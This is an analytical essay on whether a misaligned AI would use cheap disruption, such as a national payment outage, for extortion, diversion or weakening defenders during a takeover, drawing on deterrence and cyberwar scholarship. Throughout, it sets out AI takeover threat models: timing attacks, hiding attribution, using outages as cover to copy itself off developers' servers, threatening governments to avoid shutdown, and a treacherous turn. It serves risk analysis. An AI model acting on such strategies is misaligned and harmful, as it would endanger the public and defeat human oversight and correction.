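# Cheap disruption as coercion or distraction in AI takeover scenarios

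## What would a misaligned AI want from a cheap disruptive attack?

A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Many such mismatches do little harm. The outcome that worries researchers most is a takeover, in which AI systems gain power over human institutions and humans can no longer reverse it. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives the usual reason for expecting an attempt, which is that a system that plans ahead has an incentive to gather power because power helps with almost any goal. Carlsmith put the chance of a catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5 percent, then raised his estimate to more than 10 percent a year later.

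Cheap disruption is an attack that takes few resources compared with the damage or interruption it causes. The economist Thomas Schelling remarked in the preface to *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a house that takes years of labour to build can burn down in an hour for the price of a box of matches. Isegoria's *The power to hurt is a kind of bargaining power* (2026) reproduces the passage.

That comparison counts only the victim's loss. An attacker who costs a country a billion dollars does not become a billion dollars richer. Carlsmith's argument also separates damage from power. One premise is that misaligned systems will seek power in high-impact ways, causing, say, more than a trillion dollars of damage. Another is that this will scale up until nearly all humans have permanently lost power. A reader could accept the first premise and still doubt the second. To get from damage to takeover,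 an AI would need follow-on control, the ability to turn an attack's temporary effects into lasting power over territory, machines, institutions or people.

### Brute force and coercion

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the first chapter of the same book, Schelling distinguishes two uses of force. Brute force takes or destroys something directly, without needing the victim's consent. Force can also be used just to hurt, which he wrote "gains nothing and saves nothing directly". Apart from revenge and sport, hurting is useful only for coercion. Coercion means changing what a victim chooses by threatening harm, and extortion is coercion for gain.

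Brute force depends on being stronger than the opponent, and it is not enough when the attacker needs somebody's help. Schelling illustrates this with an arrest. If a heavy blow disables a man, someone has to carry him to jail, but a painful hold that eases while he walks can make him walk there himself. The Stuxnet malware of 2010 was brute force in this sense, because it destroyed Iranian centrifuges for enriching uranium without needing Iran to cooperate. The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours cites Stuxnet as a precedent for what an AI might do by hacking.

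Coercion has more conditions. The attacker has to know what the victim values, and the victim has to understand the demand and expect harm from refusing it. The victim also needs a credible assurance that complying will prevent the harm, because a victim who expects to suffer either way has no reason to give in. Finally, both sides must prefer compliance to the harm, so their interests cannot be completely opposed. An AI whose plans left no room for humans would have very little to offer in return for compliance.

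Threats also differ in whether they are meant to stop someone from doing something (deterrence) or to make someone do something (compellence). In *The Art of Commitment*, the book's second chapter, Schelling explains why compellence is usually harder. A deterrer sets up the threat and waits, preferably forever. A compeller has to move first, set a deadline and make clear how much compliance is enough. It often has to start inflicting the harm and continue until the victim acts, so it must be able to stop the harm.

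Assurances are also harder to give with compellent threats. Under deterrence, each day without an attack is evidence that the attacker is keeping its promise. A victim who gives in to a compellent threat has only the attacker's word, or its record, that a second demand will not follow. Timing can also change the type of threat. "Do not shut this system down" is a deterrent threat while the operators are still considering a shutdown, but it becomes much like a compellent threat once they have begun and would have to stop.

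Schelling describes a scene from a pirate film in which the captain holds a knife to a prisoner's throat to learn where the money is. The prisoner stays silent, and the mate laughs, because the prisoner can't tell them anything if they cut his throat. A misaligned AI could easily face the same problem. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), such a system would depend on human industry for its energy and hardware, so it would need the work of some of the people it could hurt most.

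### One outage, four purposes

Suppose that a misaligned AI stops card payments and bank transfers across one country for two days. Shops accept cash while people have any, wages arrive late, and on the third day the banks restore service. There are four possible reasons for an AI to do this, whatever method it uses.

A misaligned AI might want the outage as an end in itself, but that would take an unusual goal. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) mentions ChaosGPT, an AI agent instructed to cause harm, as an early and ineffective demonstration. But an agent that follows such instructions is doing what its user intended, so it is not misaligned in the sense used here. An AI that aims at takeover would gain nothing from the outage alone, because on the third day it would control no account, machine or official that it did not control before. To benefit directly, it would have to keep control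 of the payment system and decide who may use it, while the banks and the state tried to take it back.

An AI could use an outage as leverage by threatening to cause another. The government would care about the next outage, since no concession can undo the last one. The AI would therefore have to show that it was responsible and could do the same again after the banks had repaired whatever failed. It would also need a demand that suits the threat. A government can immediately agree to leave a particular data centre switched on and keep doing so, but building a new one takes years, and the AI would have to maintain the threat throughout. The AI's assurance that it will stop once it gets what it asked for seems to be the weakest part, because a cabinet has little reason to trust a system that has just stopped the country's payments. A more terrible threat, such as the mass death in Carl Shulman's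 hostage scenario, makes refusing more dangerous but doesn't give the government more reason to trust the AI.

An AI could use the outage as a diversion, to draw attention or resources away from another action, such as placing copies of itself on machines outside its developer's control. It would prefer to hide its involvement, so it would benefit if attribution, the work of establishing who carried out an attack, failed or pointed to a criminal gang. The other action would have to be ready, succeed within about two days while officials struggled with payments, and have results that lasted after the defenders returned to their normal work. The outage would also have to occupy the people who would otherwise have noticed that action, which is far from certain, since a bank's emergency team does not normally watch an AI company's servers. It could even prompt an investigation that nobody would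 otherwise have opened.

An AI using an attack for extortion needs the victim to know that someone is behind it and can repeat it, whereas a diversion may work best if everyone takes the outage for an accident. The AI could try to combine extortion and concealment by making demands under a false name, but it would then be seeking a concession for whoever it pretended to be, so it could not openly ask for anything that only an AI would want.

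The remaining purpose is to weaken defenders. Schelling observed that what is pure pain at one level of decision can amount to brute force at another. The German bombs of 1940 terrified Londoners, but for Churchill's government they caused inefficiency by spoiling transport and making people late for work. In a payment outage, households would likewise suffer while the state lost working hours, deliveries and some public trust. Carlsmith includes such effects among the ways an AI might gain influence. It could sow confusion and mistrust, or compromise financial institutions, governments and the means by which they share information.

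A disruptive attack helps a misaligned AI only if it weakens the people who could find the AI and switch it off, and the AI acts before they recover. Two days of unpaid bills, for example, would probably not disable a security agency, and would disrupt the AI's own supply of electricity and computers if the companies that provide them could not do business. A different AI might also be the one to benefit. Carlsmith imagines misaligned AIs that behave well for a long time after deployment because openly seeking power is not yet worth the risk, then change course once other misaligned systems have disrupted civilisation badly enough.

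### How writers on takeover treat coercion

Many accounts of how an AI might take power mention coercion, usually for a sentence or less. Carlsmith says more about it than most. In his list of eleven mechanisms that could bear on an AI's success, he mentions physical threats and blackmail as ways of controlling human labour, after payment, promises and persuasion. Under destructive capacity, he adds that threats of destruction could play a key role in how an AI pursues other ends. A footnote says an AI might have an advantage in such a contest because it may lack the "return address" that mutual deterrence requires, so humans would not know where to strike back.

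Carlsmith adds that an AI's main route to power could rely heavily on peaceful means, such as providing goods and services that people value. This makes disruption harder to justify, because an AI that is earning money and trust has something to lose. The gain from an attack has to be weighed against what the AI could have obtained by continuing to behave. Carlsmith also expects humans to notice and stop many attempts to seek power, which he calls correction. An attack makes correction more likely because it shows defenders that an attacker exists, that it is hostile, and what it can do.

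*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) divides the ways an AI could gain power over people into two kinds. Soft power works through appeal, prestige and positive persuasion, and the paper's examples include AI companions, AI-led religions and media campaigns. Hard power works through coercion and negative persuasion. The paper discusses hard power in only one sentence, which lists violence, threats of violence and threats of economic coercion. A threatened payment outage would be a threat of economic coercion, but the paper does not develop that category.

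They do argue that deception supports hard power as well as soft power, and compare Iraq's decoy tanks in the First Gulf War with AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that learned to send forces somewhere as a distraction in the video game *StarCraft II*. AlphaStar shows that an AI can learn to use a diversion, but it is weaker evidence about takeover because both players in *StarCraft* know from the start that they are at war. A feint in the game reveals no hidden hostility, while a misaligned AI that its developers still trust could lose that trust by attempting one.

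80,000 Hours lists seven techniques for gaining power and mentions blackmail and physical threats in parentheses. A short item on destructive capacity adds that being able to threaten destruction could help an AI obtain other things, such as social influence. One reader replied that, once discovered, the AI would face a conventional war against the rest of the planet and, unlike humans, would need electricity to survive. The reader offered this as an intuition about a war fought today, asked for a proper military analysis, and conceded that the balance may change as military equipment needs fewer people.

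Elsewhere, blackmail tends to mean using secrets against particular people. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* briefly mentions blackmail material that a rogue AI could use to influence people. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests that an AI that has escaped control might copy the methods of rogue states, stealing money as North Korea has done and spying on private communications to blackmail its opponents. It then describes what it calls a more direct route, in which the AI takes over robots and gains a physical foothold. Blackmail with stolen secrets needs no outage and can stay hidden if the victim keeps quiet, so it lends little support to the idea of extorting a government through public disruption.

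None of these passages works out a demand, a deadline or an assurance. One reason may be that the writers are sketching possibilities, as Carlsmith says he is. Another may be that they have a very capable AI in mind. Schelling starts by noting that a country with enough military force may not need to bargain. Similarly, an AI that could seize the machines and resources it wanted would have little use for threats. Coercion makes most sense for an AI that can hurt people but can't take what it wants from them, which is also the kind of AI with the most to fear from being discovered.

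The objection to cheap disruption, based on political scientist Erik Gartzke's argument about cyberwar, is that unless the attacker goes on to take control, the victim recovers and the attacker has mainly exposed itself. A disruptive attack therefore makes sense for a misaligned AI only if it brings a gain that outlasts the repairs and outweighs the lost secrecy. That gain could come from leverage, cover for other actions, or weakened defenders.

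## Why might an attack expose the AI, and when would it attack anyway?

The objection to cheap disruption comes from Gartzke's article *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013), which is about states. His typical case is a temporary disruption, such as a payment system that comes back on the third day. He complained that people who warned of cyberwar listed what an attacker could break without explaining what the attacker would gain. The ability to hurt people is so common that it tells us little about who will do it. Pedestrians cross in front of a waiting car, even though the driver could kill them, because the driver has nothing to gain from it.

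### Why temporary damage needs a follow-up

Gartzke expects victims to repair most damage from a cyberattack quickly and at modest cost, even when the interruption was very expensive. Victims can't recover what they lost in the meantime, so those losses give them little reason to change their policies. An attack matters politically if it shifts the balance of power afterwards or reveals a capability that victims have to plan for.

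An attacker who wants a lasting shift therefore has to exploit the interruption before it ends. Gartzke uses the military term "soft kill" for disabling a target temporarily. Artillery barrages in the First World War cleared enemy trenches, but infantry still had to advance. In the Second World War, German dive bombers drove panicked civilians onto the roads and railways the defenders needed, which helped the Germans when their ground troops were also attacking. Against Britain, where no invasion followed, the same aircraft contributed little and suffered heavy losses.

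An attacker with no follow-up can end up worse off, because the attack reveals weaknesses in the victim's defences, angers the victim and makes a counterattack more likely. Estonia, for example, became more vigilant after the cyberattacks of 2007. Gartzke calls cyberattack capabilities "use and lose", and for much the same reason he doubts they are useful for making threats.

His main comparison is with Pearl Harbor, because American officials had been warning of a "cyber Pearl Harbor". In 1941 Japan faced an American embargo and had almost no oil of its own. Its leaders knew they could not conquer the United States, so they hoped to hold back the American fleet long enough to take the oil fields of Southeast Asia, fortify the western Pacific and negotiate from that position. The plan included a follow-up to the raid and still failed. The raid missed the aircraft carriers, and the planners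 underestimated how strongly it would mobilise the American public.

Gartzke then imagines that the Japanese bombs could disable a ship only for hours, days or possibly weeks. In that case, Japan would have started a total war without delaying the American response by much, and only an invasion of the American mainland could have made the raid worthwhile. He thinks Japan's leaders would almost certainly have preferred not to start that war. Gartzke's short brief on the same argument, *Making Sense of Cyberwar* (Belfer Center, 2014), calls cyberwar with no follow-on strategy "much more foolish than the Japanese plan in 1941", since victims can repair the effects sooner.

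He therefore predicted, as few people did at the time, that cyberattacks would help strong states against weak ones. His clearest example is Russia's 2008 invasion of Georgia, when cyberattacks accompanied a ground war that Russia was able to win. By contrast, a misaligned AI without robots, territory or allies might be able to stop a country's payments, but it would have no forces to send in while they were down.

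His argument applies only partly to AI. Most of what a state wants to hold is outside computers, so Gartzke expects the follow-up to an attack to come from armies, though he allows that an attacker might permanently weaken its enemy in some other way. An AI could do that by taking over the computers that humans use to control it. Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* (2023) that the critical thing to watch is the software with which humans control an AI's motives and activities. This includes the programs that train the AI, inspect it and limit its access to the internet. If the AI took over the computers running them, humans would lose their means of correcting it, and the AI would not need an army to follow up.

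This is probably the best reply to Gartzke, but it does very little to support the case for disruption. That kind of takeover works only while humans don't notice it. Shulman describes a Potemkin village in which the developers keep getting good reports and believe they have aligned their AI. Stopping a country's payments would give them a reason to check whether the reports are true.

### What exposure would cost an AI

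An AI whose cyberattack fails has much less to fall back on than a state, which would still have its territory, army and government. Shulman points out that there are only so many giant server farms and that people can identify them. Until the AI controls human society, or has infrastructure that can run without humans, people could physically destroy its servers, or might only need to cut off their electricity.

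The AI could try to run somewhere else, but a large model is hard to hide because running it, unlike storing it, takes many chips with fast memory. In Shulman's example, one working copy of an 80-terabyte model would need 500 to 1,000 chips with 160 or 80 gigabytes each. Better software could fit many of the same abilities into a smaller model, and an AI that was already making chips could change their design, so this constraint weakens over time. Shulman concludes that an AI is most vulnerable in the earliest phases, and he would expect a takeover to begin in secret if possible.

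If one copy of an AI is exposed as hostile, people also have reason to distrust every other copy, because they all share the same weights, the numbers that determine how the AI behaves. In a later essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith describes copies of the same weights as highly correlated in their alignment. He thinks some correlation plausibly extends to fine-tuned versions, successive generations and AIs that other companies trained with similar techniques.

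An attack by one copy of an AI endangers the other copies, including any that were quietly making progress towards the same goal. This matters even if the AI doesn't care about losing the attacking copy, which Shulman thinks is likely, since training constantly creates and destroys copies, and goals that survive the process probably don't depend much on any one of them. The AI would lose the trust that keeps its servers running, while its victims could repair the damage and still switch it off.

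An attack could expose the AI, but exposure is not certain. Investigators may blame a criminal gang, or establish that an AI was responsible without identifying which one. A company may also keep using a system it suspects because a competitor is close behind. Objections to the idea that an AI would launch disruptive attacks are weaker if they assume that investigators always identify the attacker correctly and that this always leads to a shutdown.

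### The AI that waits

The best-known account of an AI avoiding exposure is the treacherous turn, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in *Superintelligence* (2014). While the AI is weak, it cooperates, and it cooperates more convincingly as it gets smarter. Once it is strong enough to win, it strikes without warning. If Bostrom is right, good behaviour from a weak AI is poor evidence of how it will behave later.

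*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, follows such an AI month by month. In the ending where the race between the United States and China continues, a misaligned AI helps the American government build factories and robots. It kills nearly everyone in 2030, when the robot economy no longer needs people. Researchers at its company find evidence of misalignment about three years before that, but an oversight committee decides to keep using the AI because a Chinese rival is only months behind. In the other ending, the same evidence leads the company to slow down and eventually shut the AI off.

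In a similar account from 2023, Shulman described humans building chip factories, computers and robots without knowing that hostile AIs control the systems that run them. The takeover may then consist of someone giving an order to a largely automated military and finding that it does not obey.

The AI in these scenarios has no use for a disruptive attack while it is weak. By cooperating, it gains the factories and robots that Gartzke's attackers would have to seize by force after a disruption, so it already controls them before its first openly hostile act. An outage halfway through construction would interrupt the work and make people wonder who had caused it.

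An AI that holds off attacking still risks being caught, because it must keep passing its developers' tests while it waits. Training pushes an AI to produce whatever its human evaluators rate highly, which Shulman notes includes good plans for suppressing an AI rebellion. Developers can also stage false opportunities to misbehave and see what the AI does. Shulman told Patel that no human coup or conspiracy has faced this level of difficulty.

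### When to use a capability that may not last

*Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) presents a simple model of the choice between acting and waiting. The attacker can exploit a particular weakness in a particular target, but may lose that ability by using it. Waiting is also risky, because the target may find and repair the weakness anyway. In each period, the attacker knows the current stakes, s, meaning what it would gain by acting now. It also knows how likely various stakes are in future, but not when they will occur.

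Four other quantities matter:

- S, or stealth, is the probability that the capability will still work in the next period if the attacker uses it now.
- P, or persistence, is the probability that it will still work in the next period if the attacker does not use it.
- w is the discount factor. At w = 0.9, a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today.
- V is the value of having the capability, counting all its possible future uses.

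Using the capability now brings the gain s, plus whatever future value survives, which is wSV. Keeping it brings wPV. The attacker should therefore act when s + wSV is at least as large as wPV, or

s ≥ wV(P − S)

The right-hand side is the future value that the attacker expects to give up by acting now. If P and S are equal, the attacker gives up no future value by acting and should take every opportunity. The larger the gap between them, the stronger the attacker's reason to wait.

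V depends in turn on how selective the attacker is. If T is the lowest stake at which it acts, and G(T) is its average gain when it does, then

V = Pr(s ≥ T)(G(T) + wSV) + (1 − Pr(s ≥ T))wPV

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with a die. The stakes each year are equally likely to be any number from 1 to 6, w is 0.9 and S is half of P. With a persistence of 0.1, the best policy is to use the capability whatever the die shows. With a persistence of 1, it is better to wait for a 4, 5 or 6. If the stakes instead double with each number, from 1 to 32, waiting for a high roll becomes even more attractive. Waiting is therefore more worthwhile when stealth is low, persistence is high and the largest stakes are rare.

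A second example shows the effect of persistence more clearly. Suppose that the stakes are equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, that w = 0.9 and that S = 0.2, so an attacker who acts has only a one in five chance of being able to act again. At the best threshold, the equation for V simplifies to V = (1 + T²)/(2(1 − wS)). Combining this with T = wV(P − S) gives a threshold of about 0.47 when P is 0.9 and about 0.17 when P is 0.5. An attacker with a 90% chance of keeping its capability if it waits therefore passes up nearly half its opportunities, while one with a 50% chance passes up only about one in six, even though both are equally likely to lose the capability by using it.

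Applying this to an AI is only illustrative, because nobody has measured S or P for a misaligned AI. According to a University of Kent blog post written the week after the paper appeared, the model's users must guess some probabilities and measure things they can't measure, such as the effect of the attack. That is a fair criticism of treating the thresholds as forecasts, but the directions in which they move are more useful than their values.

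The model also needs some changes to fit an AI. An attacker in the model risks one capability and is otherwise free to carry on, whereas an AI that gives itself away may lose everything. Axelrod and Iliev say that estimates of gain should include indirect effects, such as greater vigilance and political consequences. The simplest way to do so here is to subtract a fixed loss, L, each time the AI attacks. It should then act when s ≥ L + wV(P − S). With the same stakes, stealth and discount factor as before, the thresholds are:

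| Loss from exposure (L) | High persistence (P = 0.9) | Low persistence (P = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.55 |

If the loss is 0.5, half of the most that the AI could ever gain from one attack, even an AI whose capability is unlikely to last should pass up more than half its opportunities. If the loss is 1, it should never attack.

The model also assumes that the range of possible stakes stays the same over time, and this mismatch is harder to correct. If humans hand an AI more factories and more responsibility every year, it can expect its opportunities to improve, so waiting would be worth more than the formula implies. Someone who believes in the treacherous turn is in effect assuming that this growth outweighs everything else.

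Stuxnet, one of the paper's cases, relied on several undisclosed software flaws at once, so it probably had low persistence. Its makers took great care over stealth, even choosing to damage Iran's centrifuges rather than destroy them, and the stakes were high. The model predicts early use under these conditions, which is apparently what happened. Iran did not discover the attack for 17 months. Even so, Axelrod and Iliev estimate that it delayed the Iranian programme by only about six months, and the damage to the centrifuges seems to have lasted less than two months after the attack.

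China's use of its rare-earth exports in 2010 is closer to what a coercive AI would face, although it did not involve computers. Japan was holding the captain of a Chinese trawler after a collision near disputed islands. China controlled 97 percent of the world's exports of rare earths, which electronics and car makers need, and abruptly stopped exporting them. Japan released the captain within three days. Then Japan, the United States and others invested in production outside China so that nobody could threaten them this way again.

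Axelrod and Iliev think China should have saved its leverage for something more important than a fishing captain. China's position had high persistence, since other countries had been willingly closing their own mines, and very low stealth, since everyone could see what had happened and why. The pressure did work once, which offers an attacker some encouragement. But an AI that could make only one successful threat would have to use it to get something that made a second threat unnecessary.

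The model also implies that the more effort people put into finding unknown flaws, the less persistent any one flaw becomes, and the sooner whoever holds it should use it. In 2014 the available evidence suggested high persistence, since independent researchers had rediscovered only about 3 to 5 percent of the flaws in two major web browsers over three years. Defenders who use AI to search for flaws would presumably find more of them, which could push a misaligned AI to attack earlier. Defenders should probably accept that risk, because the AI would be attacking with fewer working capabilities and while it was easier to switch off.

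### Why an AI might not wait

Shulman gave several reasons why an AI might act before humans had finished building what it needed. If it waited, a later generation of AI might replace it, rival AIs might move first, or humans might uncover it.

Possible replacement reduces persistence, because the AI can use a flaw later only if both the flaw and the AI are still there. If a flaw has a 95 percent chance of lasting another year, and the AI has a 50 percent chance of still being in service, the chance that this AI can use the flaw next year is less than half. An AI that expects to be retired also loses less if it is exposed. In the table above, lower persistence and a smaller loss both make an attack more likely.

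Whether an AI would risk exposure by attacking depends on what it expects of its successor. An AI that wants a particular outcome, and expects its successor to want the same one, can accept being replaced. In *AI 2027*, the misaligned AI designs its successor to serve its own goals, so it has no reason to hurry. An attack is more likely when developers have changed their training methods and the AI expects its successor to oppose it.

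Rivals might also push an AI to attack early. If several misaligned AIs have incompatible goals, each has to worry that another will take over first, even when all of them would do better by waiting. Carlsmith thinks AIs with different goals could make a deal if each expected to benefit. But they would need to find one another, communicate without humans noticing, and trust what they heard. If they couldn't, the most impatient AI could determine when they all act.

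The risk of exposure is a much weaker reason not to attack when discovery is already likely. If investigators will probably identify a misaligned AI next week, it gives up only a few days of secrecy by attacking this week. Gartzke's account of Japan in 1941 describes a partly similar situation. Japan was short of resources, its leaders expected its power to decline, and war in Europe had given them a temporary opening in Asia. They took a gamble that they might have rejected if they had expected Japan's position to hold.

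Finally, an AI might misjudge its chances. Japan's commanders overestimated the damage they could do to the American fleet. Iran's 2012 cyberattack on the oil company Saudi Aramco reached 30,000 workstations but not the critical equipment, which was on isolated networks. The company finished cleaning up within four days. Axelrod and Iliev mention that errors in the attacking program suggested haste. An AI could make similar errors, or mistake a staged test for a real opportunity. Shulman expects that imperfect systems will be limited in how well they can tell when they would get away with something.

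An attack by a desperate or mistaken AI could do enormous damage, but it would not be evidence that such attacks are a good way to gain power. Gartzke makes a similar point about terrorists, comparing their interest in cyberattacks to the popularity of lotteries among people short of money, despite the poor odds.

None of these pressures favours disruption in particular. An AI that expected to be replaced could try to copy itself elsewhere, influence the training of its successor or steal money to hire people. All of these would attract less attention than stopping a country's payments, and success would give the AI a lasting benefit. To choose an outage, the AI would need a reason to think that it would help with one of these things, or that a threat would gain it more time.

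### Lawful work as an alternative

An AI that cannot win a fight could instead obey the law, sell its labour and use the proceeds to get much of what it wants. A takeover attempt is risky for any AI that is not much stronger than everyone else combined, since it would face other AIs as well as humans. Capable AIs might become far richer than people through ordinary business. Humans would then be easy to defeat, but they would also pose little threat, so the AIs would not gain much by defeating them. Such an AI would also have a reason to support property rights, because newer AIs will one day be able to rob it.

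If this is right, causing a payment outage is a particularly bad idea for an AI, because it damages the system the AI would use to collect its earnings.

The argument has serious gaps. Competition between AIs could drive down what each of them earns, and a company that owns an AI would normally keep the income. An AI might also obey the law only until it had enough power to ignore the consequences, which would look the same from outside as sincere compromise. AIs that could take over together might prefer to divide everything among themselves rather than leave humans a share. And an AI that its developers plan to retire next month has no time to get rich, so the prospect of lawful wealth would deter it least, even though it has the strongest reason to attack early.

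Carlsmith's essay offers a way to compare these possibilities. His earlier work relied on the idea that power helps with almost any goal, and he now says he left that idea too vague. Some incentive to seek power is not enough. The AI's best way of going rogue has to look better to it, all things considered, than its best way of behaving. He separates four considerations:

- how satisfied the AI is with its best option that does not involve going rogue;
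- how much it values the power it would get by succeeding, which he calls ambition;
- how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way, which he calls inhibition;
- how much it wants to avoid trying and failing.

His example is an employee who could try to steal $10 million from her company and thinks she has a 50% chance of getting away with it. Her decision depends on how much she likes her job and salary, how much she would value the money if she had to live on the run, how she feels about lying and stealing, and how bad it would be to get caught. She could want the money very much and still decide not to try.

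Carlsmith doesn't put this into a formula, but in a simple version, going rogue is worthwhile if the chance of success is greater than (N − F)/(A − F). Here A is the value of success minus whatever the AI dislikes about getting there, F is the value of failure and N is the value of behaving. Suppose success is worth 100 and failure 0. An AI that values its present situation at 40 needs a better than 40 percent chance of success. If it is about to be retired and values behaving at only 5, it needs a better than 5 percent chance. If failure is instead worth −50, because the developers would also retrain every other copy, the same AI needs a chance of about 37 percent.

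The risk of failure does much less to deter an AI that can take over easily. Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments about takeover concentrate on this case, which Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage. Such an AI is almost sure to succeed, and it has so many routes available that it can probably find one its inhibitions allow, so it needs only a little ambition to try. We can predict very little about a weaker AI from the fact that power would be useful to it, so we have to look at its actual options.

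Cheap disruption, like coercion, would mainly interest the weaker AI. Adding an outage to its plan makes sense only if that raises the chance of success despite the extra attention it attracts. The plan must also be more likely to succeed than a quiet attempt. If copying itself elsewhere in secret has a 10 percent chance of success, and doing so during an outage has a 6 percent chance, even an AI willing to act on a 5 percent chance should not attack the payment system.

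## Could an AI extort concessions by threatening disruption?

If extortion works, the AI never has to carry out the attack it threatens. Suppose the banks have recovered from the payment outage, and the AI threatens another unless the government meets its demand. Officials have a reason to give in only if they understand the demand, know its sender is the one who can attack, believe the AI is able and willing to attack again, and trust that payments will keep working if they comply.

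An AI that its developer is about to switch off would probably find willingness the easiest of these to show, since it has little left to lose. If the AI could still gain a lot by behaving well, officials might reasonably suspect a bluff.

### What a concession is worth to the victim

A victim can compare the cost of giving in with the harm it expects to avoid. Let H be the harm that the AI threatens. Let q_refuse be the probability of that harm if the victim refuses, and q_comply the probability that it happens anyway if the victim complies. The victim should comply only if the concession costs less than

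H × (q_refuse − q_comply)

Suppose another outage would cost the country $10 billion, and officials think its probability is 0.5 if they refuse the AI's demands and 0.3 if they comply. Complying would reduce the expected loss from $5 billion to $3 billion, so they should concede at most $2 billion. If they thought the outage was equally likely either way, they should concede nothing, however much it would cost.

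Now suppose the warning lets the banks find and repair some of the weaknesses the AI relies on. The probabilities fall to 0.2 and 0.15, so the most that officials should concede falls by three quarters, to $0.5 billion, even though an outage would still cost $10 billion.

Repairing the systems may be a better use of money than any concession. If the government complies without repairing anything, it still faces an expected loss of $3 billion, plus the cost of the concession. If it repairs the systems and refuses, it faces an expected loss of $2 billion, plus the cost of the repairs. So if the repairs cost less than $1 billion, the government should make them and refuse, even if the concession would cost nothing.

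The harm from a concession includes its later effects, because a government that gives in once may encourage the same AI, or somebody else, to try again. The test also assumes that the victim weighs its losses carefully. A government might concede too much out of fear or refuse a favorable deal out of pride, but an AI planning a takeover could not count on either.

### Proving the threat without spoiling it

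Gartzke is doubtful about cyber threats because an attacker can't easily prove it has a capability without losing it. He imagines a foreign power that can disable a country's mobile phones or military radios more or less at will. If it threatens to do so, the country's leaders should be sceptical, because the threat could easily be a bluff. Evidence would persuade them, but it would also help them find the weakness and fix it. The attacker may therefore prefer to strike without warning. Japan kept its plan to attack Pearl Harbor secret even from its own diplomats, because a warning would have ruined it.

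Most weapons are easier to use for threats. In *Fear and War in Cyberspace* (2013), Gartzke points out that people in a city can see an army at the gates and imagine what would happen next. Richard Nixon's reported threat to resume bombing Hanoi was believable because American aircraft had just bombed the city. He could make the threat without revealing anything about flight plans or electronic countermeasures.

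Political scientists have studied the same problem with other secret weapons. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) takes its title from the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which a Soviet machine that would destroy all life deters nobody because the Soviets have kept it secret. A government that keeps a weapon secret can't use it to influence anyone. If the government says it has the weapon, its opponent may not believe the claim, and if it demonstrates the weapon, the opponent may find a way to counter it. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines but kept quiet about it, for fear that the Soviets would make them harder to find. A spy ring told the Soviets anyway, and the Americans needed years to recover some of the tracking ability they had lost.

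Green and Long describe a partial solution, which is to show what a weapon can do while hiding how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviet Union learn that its radar-evading aircraft were effective, and apparently fed it misleading technical information about them. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter the aircraft. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, also thinks a state can reveal what it can do and keep the technical details secret. He also warns that a completely secret weapon may perform badly when it is used, because its owner has never practised with it under realistic conditions.

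An AI could try something similar by causing a short outage and concealing the cause. This would prove more than a bare claim, but it would give investigators an incident to study. Even without finding the cause, the banks could reduce the harm from another outage, for example by helping shops to take payments offline.

The AI would be in a much better position if it had many weaknesses to choose from. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long argue that states are more likely to reveal a secret capability when they could duplicate it and when the opponent may struggle to respond. An AI that found new weaknesses faster than the banks repaired old ones would meet both conditions. It could use one as proof and keep the others, and the probability of an outage after a refusal might stay at 0.5 despite the repairs. A long run of successful attacks would also be fairly good evidence of future capabilities,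 which Gartzke says attackers cannot demonstrate. Whether an AI could manage such a run depends on how quickly defenders, who can use AI too, find the same weaknesses.

Even a real ability to cause disruption may be too unreliable for extortion. In *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation*, Borghard and Lonergan argue that a state wanting to retaliate by cyberattack may have no suitable capability at that moment, and that the effects are uncertain even if it does. An AI that sets a deadline needs an attack that will work when the deadline passes. If it has already started an outage to add pressure, it also needs to be able to end it.

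### Knowing whom to satisfy

Gartzke points out that anonymity is a serious disadvantage for an attacker making demands, because a victim can't concede to an attacker it can't identify. Attackers often want to stay anonymous, and people who worry about cyberwar usually count this as an advantage for them, since the victim can't retaliate either. Yet terrorists spend a lot of effort publicising their attacks, and vandals sign their work even though a signature makes them easier to catch.

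The sender of a demand may also have had nothing to do with the attack. Suppose officials would pay up to $2 billion if they were sure the sender was the real attacker, but they think there is only a one in four chance of this. Paying an impostor would not prevent anything, so their limit falls to $0.5 billion. If they pay without checking, they can expect many more false claims.

An attacker can prove responsibility without revealing its identity, much as an anonymous kidnapper can send a photograph of the hostage. That may be enough to extort money, but an AI that demands that its developer leave it running has to identify itself, which also tells officials which system to switch off.

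Extortion is harder when thousands of copies of an AI are running, because officials might learn which model made the threat without learning which copy. They would have to judge whether a promise from one copy would restrain the rest. Copies with the same goals might honour it, but their shared goals would also give officials a reason to distrust every copy.

### What states have achieved

Valeriano and Jensen (2019), in *The Myth of the Cyber Offense*, examined 272 documented cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016 and judged that only 11, or 4 percent, had produced even a temporary political concession. Most of the 11 belonged to long American counterespionage efforts, usually against China or Russia. In all 11 cases, the attacking state also used other means, such as negotiation, economic sanctions or military threats.

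The Obama administration combined these instruments in response to Chinese hacking, retaliating covertly and also pursuing a diplomatic agreement in 2015 to limit cyber-enabled economic warfare. American cyber operations against North Korea's missile programme, however, failed to stop it. None of the 11 concessions came from cyberattacks alone, but an AI with no diplomats, sanctions or army would have nothing else to rely on.

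The 4 percent figure does not measure how often cyber threats succeed. Of the 272 operations, 148 were espionage, which is usually meant to go unnoticed. Another 89 were disruptions, such as flooding a website with traffic, and 35 tried to damage or destroy part of the target's networks. Even if all 11 concessions had come from the 124 operations that were not espionage, the rate would be only about 9 percent. But many of those 124 were probably harassment or signals of displeasure, with no specific demand attached. The count also leaves out any threat that worked before the attacker had to act.

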